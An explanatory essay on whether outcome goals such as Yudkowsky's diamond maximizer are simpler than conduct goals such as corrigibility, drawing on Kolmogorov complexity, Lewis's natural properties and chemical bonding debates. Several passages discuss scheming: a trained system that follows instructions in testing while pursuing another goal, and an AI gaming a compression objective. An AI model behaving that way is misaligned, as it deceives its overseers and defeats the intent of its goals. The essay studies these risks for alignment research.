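# Hidden complexity in simple-looking outcome goals such as making diamonds

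## Why are goals about outcomes thought to be simpler than goals about conduct?

An outcome goal is a goal about how the world turns out, whatever actions bring that about. A conduct goal is a goal about how to act, such as following instructions, not deceiving anyone, or accepting correction. People who try to predict what advanced AI systems will pursue often think outcome goals are simpler. Both kinds can be stated briefly in English ("make as much diamond as possible" has six words and "do what the operator intends" has five), so the supposed difference is in what the words refer to. Diamond is a material with a known structure, while an operator's intentions involve a person, a mind, and some way of deciding which of that mind's many wishes count. The diamond maximizer, an imagined agent whose only goal is that as much diamond as possible should exist, is a good case for checking whether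 the difference is real.

### Goals, world models and ontologies

Wanting dinner on the table by seven is an outcome goal, and a takeaway meets it as well as cooking does. Wanting to follow a grandmother's recipe is a conduct goal, so a takeaway wouldn't meet it, however good the food. Most hosts have both kinds of goal, and an AI system could too. One conduct goal that often comes up in AI safety is corrigibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates with its developers or users when they step in to correct it.

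The clause "whatever actions bring that about" limits what counts as an outcome goal. A complete history of the world includes everything the agent did, so a ranking of histories could encode any rule of conduct. For example, putting every history in which the agent lied at the bottom would make honesty look like a goal about outcomes. The term "outcome goal" excludes such rankings and covers only those in which an action counts through its results. The results need not come at a final moment, so the amount of diamond summed over all of time is an outcome in this sense.

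Theorists usually write an outcome goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent tries to make that number as large as possible on average. Suppose a commuter assigns 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. The bus arrives on time nine days in ten and the car seven, so the bus averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the car 7, and the commuter takes the bus. A diamond maximizer does the same arithmetic, with the amount of diamond as the number.

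The commuter predicts how each trip will go using a mental picture of the town, including its roads, its rush hour and its unreliable bridge. The nine in ten comes from this picture, which is a world model, meaning an agent's internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict what its actions will do. Engineers can write a world model by hand for a board game, but for anything as messy as a town, an AI system has to learn most of it from data.

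Every world model has an ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties it can use to describe the world. A street map has roads and junctions, while the water company's plan of the same town has pipes and valves. Both can be accurate, but nobody could follow the instruction "avoid the one-way streets" using only the water company's plan.

Goals have the same problem. De Blanc noted in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that a programmer who writes a utility function by hand, giving each possible state a number, has to understand the ontology in which those states appear. Programmers normally understand an ontology they designed, but they may well not understand one that an agent has learned from experience.

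### The diamond maximizer

The thought experiment comes from *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on Arbital, a wiki for explaining technical subjects. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the founders of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He asked for a description of a computer program that would produce about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program may assume a finite computer bigger than any that could exist, so computing time is not a constraint and the remaining problem is knowing what to calculate.

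Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is physically well defined. It consists of carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, and chemists agree on which. Much of the worry about AI goals concerned what he called the complexity of value: people care about a great many things, and no short formula captures them. That complexity could explain a failure to turn "make the world good" into a program, but not a failure to do the same for "make diamond". Yudkowsky still judged the diamond problem extremely hard, and concluded that part of the difficulty of alignment has nothing to do with human values being complicated. He added that nobody could say how to create lots of diamond with unlimited computing power, let alone how to create value with a limited amount.

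A precisely defined goal should, at least in theory, also avoid two other familiar problems. Yudkowsky called one an unforeseen maximum, where the highest-scoring outcome is something the programmer never thought of, and the other edge instantiation, where it is a grotesque extreme of what the programmer had in mind. If the definition picks out only diamond, the highest-scoring outcome is a great deal of diamond, which is what the programmer asked for.

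The enormous computer would be a physical object inside the world the agent is trying to change, so the agent would still have to reason about its own hardware, any helper programs it builds, and perhaps other agents able to predict its choices. Yudkowsky therefore also described an easier version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, whose computer is separate from the world it acts on and which faces no such predictors. He thought it plausible that the main difficulty remaining in this version is ontology identification, which means finding what the goal refers to inside a world model whose form nobody knew in advance. As of 2015 he regarded even this version as unsolved.

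So diamond entered the discussion as a goal with simple content that nobody knew how to write into a program. A goal could be very hard to write into a program and still be quite easy for a training process to produce by accident. The difficulty of specifying a goal therefore doesn't settle how likely it is to arise unintentionally, which is mostly what the argument about simplicity concerns.

### The dispute in four steps

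Each step answers the one before it.

1. Outcome goals are short, so training or reflection may favour them. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on what training tends to produce, imagines a system whose stored goal amounts to "gold coins" beside one that has to store the whole of a complicated training objective.

2. Conduct goals could be just as short. "Do as told" is three words, and Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, thinks that a system which already has the concept may need almost nothing more in order to pursue it.

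3. The words in conduct goals hide great complexity. Told by whom, and with how much left unsaid? "Intent" and "norm" invite questions of the same sort.

4. "Diamond" may hide complexity too. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's page that he was sceptical that the diamond problem is much easier than what people really care about.

Length is only part of the reason for the first step. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that training which rewards a system for getting checkable tasks right selects for succeeding "by any means necessary". That pressure would push a system toward caring about results, however many bits it took to describe them. Byrnes also sets out an "Internal Competition Argument", in which an AI with mixed preferences reflects on them and ends up with preferences only about outcomes. He offers it as a possible source of Yudkowsky's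 views, though a commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objected that Yudkowsky never seems to claim that all of a superintelligent AI's preferences would concern future outcomes. Neither argument requires outcome goals to be short, so neither would be weakened if "diamond" turned out to be as complicated as "intent".

Goals about conduct can also seem more complex because rules of conduct often look like constraints added to an outcome goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than X alone. Similarly, an agent that must make diamond and also obey its operators has a pure diamond maximizer's whole goal plus an extra requirement. But this gives no reason to think that obedience alone is more complex than making diamond.

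### What hangs on the answer

Suppose a developer trains a system to follow instructions, and it follows them in every test. The system may care about following instructions, or it may care about something else entirely and have worked out that following instructions is how to get through training. The developer can't tell which from the tests. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that training on outward behaviour is a very imprecise way to specify a goal, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

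This can happen even when the developers reward exactly the right thing. Google DeepMind (2022) described an agent, a blue blob, that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow a red blob that knew the order. As long as the red blob gets the order right, "follow the red blob" and "visit the spheres in order" earn the same reward, so the training gives no basis for preferring one goal to the other. If the red blob visits the spheres in the wrong order, the two goals require different behaviour.

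When several goals fit the training equally well, which one a model learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its built-in lean toward some solutions over others. Hubinger borrows an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an image classifier is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. The classifier goes by colour every time, although going by shape would have fitted the training data just as well. If the bias is toward simplicity, knowing which goals are simple gives some indication of which goals to expect.

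Carlsmith considers an extreme case of predicting an AI's goals from their simplicity. Suppose that training selects very hard for simple goals, that the route it takes does not matter, and that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal available. Then one should expect a hydrogen maximizer, even if the training was all about gold coins and never involved hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the route. Still, someone who believes that "diamond" is a much simpler goal than "do as told" has a reason to expect systems that pursue some odd material goal and behave well in testing because that serves the goal later. If the two are about equally simple, that reason no longer applies, though others may remain.

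Developers mostly rely on goals about conduct. Herd, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, calls instruction-following the de facto main target of current alignment work and thinks it is easier to achieve than an AI that shares human values. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, wants safety to rest mainly on motives that apply to actions, such as an aversion to seizing power, because they tolerate more error. He argues that a slightly wrong long-term outcome goal can be disastrous if a powerful enough system pursues it to the limit, while a somewhat flawed aversion to seizing power can still hold in every situation the system actually meets.

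The bet looks better if conduct goals are defined sharply enough for training to find them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses the hope that a "clear, crisp distinction" separates an agent that is truly corrigible from one that only appears so. Yudkowsky also uses "crisp" to describe diamond. If diamond is less crisp than it looks, then vagueness is a problem for outcome goals too, not only for conduct goals that depend on "intent". But if diamond really is crisp and "intent" is not, training may find the wrong goal more easily than the right one.

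Which of these holds depends on how one measures simplicity, and Carlsmith complains that discussions of the subject are often vague about that. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the length of the plan needed to reach it. By that measure, making as much diamond as physics allows must be one of the most complex goals anyone has described, far more complex than fetching coffee on request. People who call the diamond goal simple are thinking of its description, but the length of a description depends on the language used, so the choice of language can affect the comparison. For a system that already has a rich world model, Carlsmith thinks only the additional complexity of making "diamond" or "do as told" the goal counts, because the system already understands both.

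## Simple in which language?

A goal's description length is the number of bits in the shortest statement of it, which depends on the language used. English is too imprecise for this, so theorists use programming languages, where a description of something is a program that prints it. A string of "ab" repeated a thousand times has a very short description, because a program can print it with a simple loop. But a program that prints two thousand random letters almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole list.

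The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is usually written K_U(x), where U is the programming language. U has to be universal, meaning that it can express any computable procedure, as Python and LISP can. No program can compute K_U(x) for every x, because that would require knowing which candidate programs never stop running. Someone who finds a program that prints x has an upper limit on K_U(x), but usually can't prove that no shorter program exists.

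This scheme applies to goals if we treat them as programs. The diamond maximizer's utility function could be a program that reads a description of a possible world and returns the amount of diamond in it. The goal's complexity is then the length of the shortest program that does this.

### The cost of changing languages

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

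|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a U program that runs V programs. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for every x. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

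*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies this to LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a similar remark by Kolmogorov, that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* has what amounts to a unique value. The novel is millions of bits long even after compression, so the length of an interpreter hardly affects the total.

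Goals like "make diamond" and "do as told" may be far shorter than a novel. Suppose that the diamond goal takes 300 bits in U, the obedience goal takes 900, and c is 10,000. In V the diamond goal could take up to 10,300 bits and the obedience goal up to 10,900, so the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter. Moving from U to V can change the length of each goal by at most c bits, so the shorter goal is guaranteed to stay shorter only if the gap in U is more than 2c. In this example the gap is 600 bits, and it would have to be more than 20,000.

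Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that if one string is simpler than another, someone can always construct a universal machine that reverses their order. One way is to take an ordinary programming language and add a rule that a certain very short program means "run this long program". The long program is then part of the machine, so its length no longer counts toward the string's complexity. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, since any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

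Delahaye and Zenil wanted to exclude such made-to-order machines, and looked for orderings on which ordinary ones agree. They ran all 4,096 two-state, two-symbol Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers that write on a tape, and counted how often each string of three binary digits came out. They did the same with 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. On the Turing machines, 000 and 111 made up about 87 per cent of the output. When strings that are mirror images or opposites of each other were grouped together, the groups had the same order of frequency on both kinds of machine. This is some evidence that simplicity doesn't depend entirely on the machine, but it covers only three-digit strings, not concepts such as "diamond" or "obey".

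### Diamond and obedience in different vocabularies

The order can also change without any trickery. Imagine a chemist's language with a primitive word "carbon" and, for every atom, a list of the atoms it has bonds to. A rough diamond count takes one line:

*count the carbon atoms that have bonds to four other carbon atoms*

A full definition of diamond would need more than this, but the line is enough for a toy example. Now suppose the language has words only for quarks, electrons and fields. Before writing the same line, a programmer has to supply several definitions:

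- A proton is two up quarks and a down quark that the strong force holds together, and a neutron is one up and two down.
- A nucleus is a cluster of protons and neutrons, and a carbon nucleus has six protons.
- A bond is an arrangement of electrons that holds two atoms together, with some rule for how strong the hold must be.

Each of these would take many lines of code. "Holds together" summarizes a lot of physics, and the programmer has to define it before using it. The final line is unchanged and counts the same atoms. In the chemist's language, the word "carbon" and the bond lists already included all this work.

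Obedience, stated as "do whatever the operator asks", is also one line in a language with primitives for agents, requests and carrying out a request. A programmer who has only atoms and bonds must say which collections of atoms are people, which of those people is the operator, which vibrations in the air count as requests, and which later arrangements of atoms count as having carried out those requests.

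In a chemist's language, diamond has a short description and obedience a very long one. The reverse is true in a language for running an office, which has words for staff, requests and deadlines but none for atoms. People designed both languages for ordinary purposes, not to make either goal look simple.

In the language of quarks and fields, making diamonds and obeying an operator both take long descriptions, and obedience looks longer. The operator is made of atoms, so a definition that builds a person up from particles has to cover much of the chemistry that diamond needs and then go further. This is plausible, but it assumes that the definition has to start from particles. A programmer might instead identify agents by their behavior, whatever they are made of, and skip most of the chemistry.

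### What comes free

Diamonds are easier to describe in a language that already has the word "carbon", because the description can leave out some of the chemistry. Conditional description length accounts for this. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. For example, someone holding a phone directory can find a ten-digit number from the words "the third plumber". K(goal | world model) is therefore the number of extra bits needed to state a goal, given a world model and all its concepts.

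Conditional lengths add up in a convenient way. Apart from a small correction,

K(world model and goal) = K(world model) + K(goal | world model).

If two systems share a world model and differ only in their goals, only the second term differs between them. Hubinger's comparison of gold coins with a complicated training objective has this form. As Carlsmith describes it, the systems share a world model and a procedure for finding good plans, and only the contents of a "goal slot" vary. Carlsmith doubts that real systems separate so neatly into these parts. For instance, a system that hides its goal may need extra machinery to work out when to hide it.

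People who call a goal simple may have any of three different lengths in mind.

| Measured from | What comes free | Counting diamond | Obeying the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Words for quarks, electrons and fields | Protons, nuclei and bonds, then one line | People, requests and carrying them out, then one line |
| Nothing | A bare programming language | The necessary physics as well | The necessary physics as well, unless a definition can avoid it |
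| A learned world model | Every concept the model contains | A way to pick out its concept of diamond | A way to pick out its concept of obeying |

The argument that diamond is simple because chemists agree on its structure is about how long its description is in terms of physics. Predictions about which goals training will produce usually depend on how long a goal's description is given a learned world model, since the system already has the concepts. One goal could have a much shorter description than another in terms of physics but the same length given the model. Basing a prediction about training on the chemistry of diamond therefore requires a separate argument.

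A small K(goal | world model) doesn't make the goal easy to write. Twenty bits may be enough to pick out the model's concept of diamond, but the programmer in Yudkowsky's problem could still have no idea which twenty bits to use.

Conditioning on a world model doesn't eliminate the constant c. An interpreter still has to read the model, and a different interpreter could give a different concept the shortest description. If the descriptions are only tens of bits long, even a short interpreter can reverse their order. Carlsmith says he isn't sure when such constants matter to arguments about AI goals. The theorem doesn't justify ignoring the constants when the differences in length are this small.

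### Grue and natural properties

A language with a word for carbon seems reasonable and one with a special symbol for some random string seems rigged, but it is hard to explain the difference by counting words. *Natural Properties*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1954. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. "Bleen" means the same with the colours swapped. To us, "grue" looks like a compound of "green" and "blue". But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would see green as the compound, and their definition of it would be as long as our definition of grue: something is green if it is grue and someone observes it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody observes it before t.

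Goals can be grue-like too. Let "gramond" mean diamond before 2050 and graphite from then on, and let "diamite" mean graphite before 2050 and diamond from then on. In a language where those two words are basic, "make gramond" is short, and "make diamond" has to be written as "make gramond before 2050 and diamite from then on".

One response is that some vocabularies fit the structure of the world better than others. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". He argued that a small minority of them, which he called natural properties, are special because sharing them makes things resemble each other and because they account for what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, and discovering the perfectly natural properties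 is the job of physics. Being negatively charged may be one of them. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, being either negatively charged or part of a spoon is much less natural.

Lewis needed the distinction partly because a theory's vocabulary can hide its complexity, just as a machine can have a long program built into it. He thought that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true theory best balances simplicity and informativeness. But anyone can make a theory trivially simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then has one axiom, "everything is F". Lewis therefore proposed comparing theories only when their axioms use words for perfectly natural properties. He admitted that explaining what makes one formulation simpler than another was still an unsolved problem, but thought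 it would be hopeless if all vocabularies were equally good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he extended this in a later book into a way of ranking all properties. One property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. If physics supplies the perfectly natural properties, this amounts to measuring the length of a property's definition in terms of physics, and adding the claim that physics is objectively the right place to start.

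Diamond should rank fairly high on this scale. In the encyclopedia's examples, being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules ranks above being a cappuccino, and diamond, as a regular arrangement of one element, is much more like carbon dioxide. It is not perfectly natural, since defining it requires defining protons and bonds, but it is far more natural than gramond.

Intent should do worse, although Lewis ranked neither of them. His closest example is heat. Having fast-moving molecules is a fairly natural property of a region. Having whatever plays the role of heat, by producing its familiar effects, is much less natural. Many different things could play that role, and which one does depends on the rest of the world. Similarly, he says that people in pain have in common only that each is in some state that plays the role of pain, and presumably not the same state in every case. On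 his account, an intention is also partly a matter of what it typically causes, so "what the operator intends" resembles the role of heat more than it resembles molecular motion.

This would give some objective support to the belief that outcome goals are simpler, at least for diamond. But Lewis used naturalness to explain how a mental state can be about one thing rather than another. He didn't think it draws minds toward natural goals. In one example, someone doing sums intends to add rather than to "quadd", which matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 beyond some limit. Addition is more natural, so it is the correct interpretation unless something specifically favours quadding. By the same reasoning, an observer should say that a system which has always made diamond wants diamond rather than gramond, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. This is a rule for interpreting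 systems, and it doesn't predict which ones training will produce.

### Objections to the ranking

Some critics reject the idea that any property is objectively more natural than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people project their own concerns onto the world when they rank properties this way. Others accept the ranking but doubt that definition length can produce it. Theodore Sider worried in 1995 that many familiar properties, such as green, have only infinitely long definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, and so would all rank as equally natural. Diamond and intent could tie in the same way. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Natural Properties*, Sider had become more optimistic about finite definitions by 2011, but thought length might not be the only thing that counts. The notes add that the ranking may depend on which ways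 of combining simple predicates a definition can use, in which case one would have to specify the grammar as well as the vocabulary.

There are two objections to the low ranking of intent. According to the notes, Gómez Sánchez argued in 2022 that being in pain is more natural than certain properties with strictly simpler definitions. If that is right, a long definition in terms of particles doesn't show that a mental property is unnatural, and intent's low ranking is less secure. The second objection comes from dualism, the view that mind is something over and above physics. A dualist may count some mental properties or relations as perfectly natural, and the encyclopedia includes judgment among the candidates. Intent might then have a short definition. The comparison between diamond and intent, and any forecast about AI training based on it, would depend awkwardly on whether dualism is true.

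A further objection is that no single ranking can do everything philosophers want. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Natural Properties* (2011) lists separate roles that natural properties are supposed to play, including having short definitions, making things similar, and appearing in the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural properties are supposed to be easier to refer to and think about, and that short definitions and easy reference might not coincide. This is the most damaging objection for AI goals, because the inference from "diamond has a short definition in physics" to "diamond is an easy goal for a system to acquire" assumes that they do.

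A speaker may not know whether a word names one substance or several. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people had been using "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Before that, maximizing jade would have seemed as precise a goal as maximizing turquoise.

### Simplicity inside a network

Carlsmith starts from the AI system and distinguishes several meanings of "simple" in arguments about what training favours. He calls Hubinger's measure re-writing simplicity. To apply it, one works out what a large, messy network does, re-writes that in a language such as Python, and measures the length of the code. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, and all the difficulties about languages apply to it.

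Parameter simplicity measures roughly how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) the network uses to encode something. Carlsmith often prefers this measure, though he leaves open exactly how to interpret it. It doesn't require choosing an outside language, because it is defined by the network itself. It also suggests why training might favour simplicity. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which probably earns more reward.

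Carlsmith warns against a third use of "simple", which he calls trivial simplicity. Suppose a murderer is equally likely to be any of a thousand townspeople. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and some people would call it simpler for that reason. If "simple" just means "probable beforehand", then "training tends to produce simple goals" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Occam's razor is a real claim only if one can measure simplicity separately from probability and then find that simple hypotheses are more often true.

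Carlsmith suspects that many discussions in computer science assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He grants that different measures often agree, but he thinks this could have many explanations, and he doesn't want to assume realism. A realist could cite the agreement among small machines about three-digit strings. Lewis's theory would also help a realist, but only with properties in the world, not with how a network stores its concepts. Carlsmith observes that "threat" plausibly strikes people as a simple concept and "hydrogen" doesn't, because threats mattered much more to human ancestors. If simplicity were measured by the length of a definition in terms of physics, "hydrogen" would be the simpler concept.

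A bias toward simplicity has some experimental support. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard suggesting that a network with randomly chosen parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. The measure of simplicity was LZ complexity, which is related to how well a file compresses. Carlsmith says he hasn't looked into this in depth, and an experiment he points to used functions from a string of binary inputs to a single binary output, which are very different from a goal about diamond. He also gives a reason to expect less of this bias in goals than in beliefs. If simplicity helps a network because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, that explains why its beliefs would be simple, but it doesn't explain why its goals would be, because there are no true goals for them to match unless there are objective moral truths.

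A concept might instead be simple for a network because it came up often in training. Carlsmith notes that this would also favor the goal the developers intended, since training revolves around that goal. A system trained to follow instructions has used "what the user is asking for" on almost every task, but it may hardly ever have needed the structure of diamond. Obedience could then take fewer parameters to specify as a goal than making diamonds, although Carlsmith thinks such differences are probably very small in either direction.

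## How much does a definition of diamond have to say?

A rule that counts carbon atoms with bonds to four other carbon atoms fits on one line, but it leaves open what a bond is, when the atoms must have their bonds, and how to add up the results. Yudkowsky gave a fuller definition along with the thought experiment. It has four parts:

- A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, which the strong force holds together.
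- The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms.
- The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend with such bonds. This is a measure of time from the theory of relativity.
- The reader can choose a more precise meaning for "bound" and decide how to treat quantum measure. Yudkowsky wrote that "any crisp definition will do", with the proviso that we should be confident the highest score won't go to something people wouldn't call diamond, which would be an unforeseen maximum.

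### Which materials count

A small change to the definition can change which material the agent makes. An early version of Yudkowsky's page defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to three other carbon atoms, instead of four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three such bonds, so an agent that followed this definition would have made graphite. Yudkowsky corrected the number after a reader asked about it.

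The programmer also has to specify "exactly six" protons. A silicon nucleus has fourteen, so it literally contains six, and silicon forms crystals with the same structure as diamond. Without "exactly", the agent could make its crystals from the silicon in the Earth's crust, which is far more plentiful than the carbon. "Any number of neutrons" means rarer forms of carbon, such as carbon-14, count too.

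With the right numbers in place, the definition gives these results:

| Material | What it is | Carbon atoms that count |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Flat sheets of carbon | None |
| Adamantane | A ten-carbon molecule shaped like one cage of the diamond crystal | None |
| Neopentane | A carbon atom with four others around it, and hydrogen on the outside | One in five |
| Diamond dust | Crystals 5 nanometres across | About seven in eight |
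| A diamond 1 cm across | An ordinary large crystal | All but about one in twenty million |
| Lonsdaleite | Carbon with the same bonds as diamond but differently stacked layers | All except those at the surface |
| BC8 | A form that physicists predict for carbon at about ten million atmospheres | All except those at the surface |

The figure for dust is a rough estimate. Diamond has about 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a ball 5 nanometres across has about 11,500. About 1,300 of these are on the surface, at 16 to 18 per square nanometre, and lack a fourth carbon neighbour. They make up 11 or 12 per cent of the total, and more if the surface is rough.

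Most of these results are harmless. A chemist might object that adamantane is a tiny piece of diamond and deserves some credit, but giving it credit wouldn't change what the agent builds, because the agent would take the molecule apart for its carbon either way. It would also take neopentane apart, since the carbon atoms that don't count there could count in a crystal. The rule about surfaces favours big crystals over dust, but the advantage of extra size becomes negligible long before a crystal is big enough to see.

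The definition also usefully limits how high a material can score. Each carbon atom either counts or doesn't, so no material can score noticeably more per atom than a large diamond. A maximizer would therefore prefer another material only if it matched diamond's score and took fewer resources to make or was easier to preserve. Lonsdaleite and BC8 are candidates. If BC8 turned out to last longer, a maximizer with this definition would make BC8 and no diamond.

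Whether that would be a failure depends on what we call diamond. Lonsdaleite is also called hexagonal diamond, and many people would accept a universe full of it, but BC8 is harder to accept. A programmer could exclude both by adding one clause to the definition about how the atoms around neighbouring carbons line up. Naming lonsdaleite as an exception would work less well, because carbon can also form crystals that mix lonsdaleite's stacking with ordinary diamond's.

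### What counts as a bond

The definition relies on facts about which atoms are bonded to which others. In 1916 the chemist Gilbert Lewis proposed that a covalent bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry* (2011), quantum mechanics makes this picture hard to keep. Electrons have no individual identities, so a bond can't consist of two particular electrons. Electrons also spread out over the whole molecule.

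*Challenges to the Structural Conception of Bonding* (Weisberg, 2008) compares a series of models of the hydrogen molecule, which has two nuclei and two electrons. Each model predicts how far apart the atoms sit and how much energy it takes to separate them.

| What the model allows | Energy (kJ/mol) | Distance (picometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Each electron stays with its own nucleus | 24 | 90 |
| The electrons can swap places | 303 | 86.9 |
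| Both electrons can also be near the same nucleus | 388 | 74.9 |
| Measured values | 458 | 74.1 |

The more freely a model lets electrons spread, the better its predictions. A 1968 model with a hundred adjustable terms came within 0.01 kJ/mol of the measured energy. Weisberg concluded that this rules out any straightforward version of the idea that a bond is a region of electrons between two atoms that holds them together, though he allowed that a revised version might survive.

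Chemistry World's *Ionic, covalent, metallic and more* describes the philosopher Robin Hendry's distinction between two conceptions of chemical bonds, which underlies this argument. On the structural conception, bonds are parts of a molecule that link particular atoms. On the energetic conception, there is only bonding, meaning that a molecule has less energy than its separate atoms would. Yudkowsky's phrase "exactly four" assumes something like the structural conception, because it requires countable bonds. If only the energetic conception is right, the definition has to count something else.

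The structural conception has defenders. Scerri (2022), in *A commentary on Weisberg's critique of the 'structural conception' of chemical bonding*, replied that both conceptions remain viable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chemists have used structural bonds to describe more than 100 million compounds, which would be hard to explain if the bonds corresponded to nothing real. The energetic conception also has a counterexample, a molecule that seems to become less stable when a bond forms. V. A. Seifert, who wrote the Chemistry World article, treats bonds as real patterns in how electrons and nuclei interact.

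A maximizer needs a rule that settles whether any two atoms are bonded, and bonds could be real patterns without providing such a rule. The chemist Richard Bader proposed one based on the density of electrons, which chemists can calculate and measure with X-rays. Under his rule, two atoms are bonded if a ridge of high density runs between them. But the rule counts an argon atom inside a ball of sixty carbon atoms as bonded to all sixty, even though argon almost never forms bonds.

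A helium atom inside an adamantane cage poses a similar problem. Haaland, Shorokhov and Tverdova (2004), in *Topological Analysis of Electron Densities*, calculated that lines of high electron density run from the helium to four of the carbon atoms. Yet letting the helium out would release 645 kJ/mol, so the atoms are pushing each other apart. Papers disagree about whether a definition from IUPAC, the body that sets chemical terminology, counts this as bonding. Strenalyuk and Haaland (2008), in *Chemical Bonding in the Inclusion Complex of He in Adamantane (He@adam)*, applied the definition and found no bonds between helium and carbon. *Bonding or Nonbonding?* argues that the definition does include this interaction, because the helium and the cage form a stable or nearly stable whole.

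None of this changes the amount of diamond, which depends only on bonds between carbon atoms. But chemists also disagree about some of those bonds. The smallest propellane, for example, is a molecule with five carbon atoms. Two of them are each bonded to the other three, and chemists dispute whether those two are also bonded to each other. If they are, each of the two has four carbon neighbours and may count as diamond; otherwise, none of the five atoms counts.

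In *The inverted bond in [1.1.1]propellane is a charge-shift bond*, Wu, Gu and colleagues found a strong central bond that is neither classically covalent nor classically ionic. If so, the word "covalent" in Yudkowsky's definition excludes it, and the count is zero again. In *An excursion from normal to Inverted C-C bonds shows a clear demarcation*, Shaik, Chen and colleagues compared sixteen carbon-carbon bonds and sorted them into two families, one covalent and one like propellane's central bond. That bond was still in dispute in 2025, when Heinz and Lüchow published *Questioning the Central Bond in [1.1.1]Propellane*.

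However chemists settle this, a maximizer won't stockpile propellane, because even if two in five of its carbon atoms count, it is still far worse than diamond. Almost any rule handles diamond easily. Each atom has four neighbours at 0.154 nanometres and the next nearest are at 0.252, so a cutoff of 0.2 nanometres gives the same answer as one of 0.18.

Atoms vibrate constantly, so the programmer still has to choose how close together or how strongly attached they must be to count as "bound", and for how long. Hendry (2016), in *Structure as Abstraction*, argues that chemical structure is relative to scales of energy, time and length, so one substance can have different structures at different scales. One possible rule is that two carbon nuclei are bound if the average distance between them over a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) is less than 0.2 nanometres.

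This rule is precise enough to program. Choosing one value from about a thousand candidates takes 10 bits, so the distance and the duration together take about 20. The rule has some odd consequences. For example, if gravity squeezed the centre of an enormous diamond to less than half its normal volume, twelve more atoms would come within 0.2 nanometres of each atom there. Each atom would then have sixteen neighbours and no longer count as diamond, so the agent would keep its diamonds too small for this to happen, which few people who wanted diamonds would mind.

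### When a precise definition picks the wrong thing

People might mind other consequences of the distance rule. At high enough pressure, many of the atoms in molten carbon could have four close neighbours, and some might keep them for a picosecond. If most did, an agent could find it easier to leave carbon molten inside giant planets than to crystallize it. The agent would score nearly as high per atom, and the universe would contain very little diamond. This is speculative, but the rule doesn't exclude it.

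According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, such mistakes happen because the programmer checks that the best-scoring option on a short list is good, but the AI searches a much longer list.

In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, meaning how much better it gets at summarizing what it observes. He expected this to produce science and art. The goal was short and precise, but its highest-scoring outcome had nothing to do with either. Yudkowsky replied to Schmidhuber that the AI could do better by building a device that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Each time the device revealed a key, data that had looked random would suddenly become very easy to compress.

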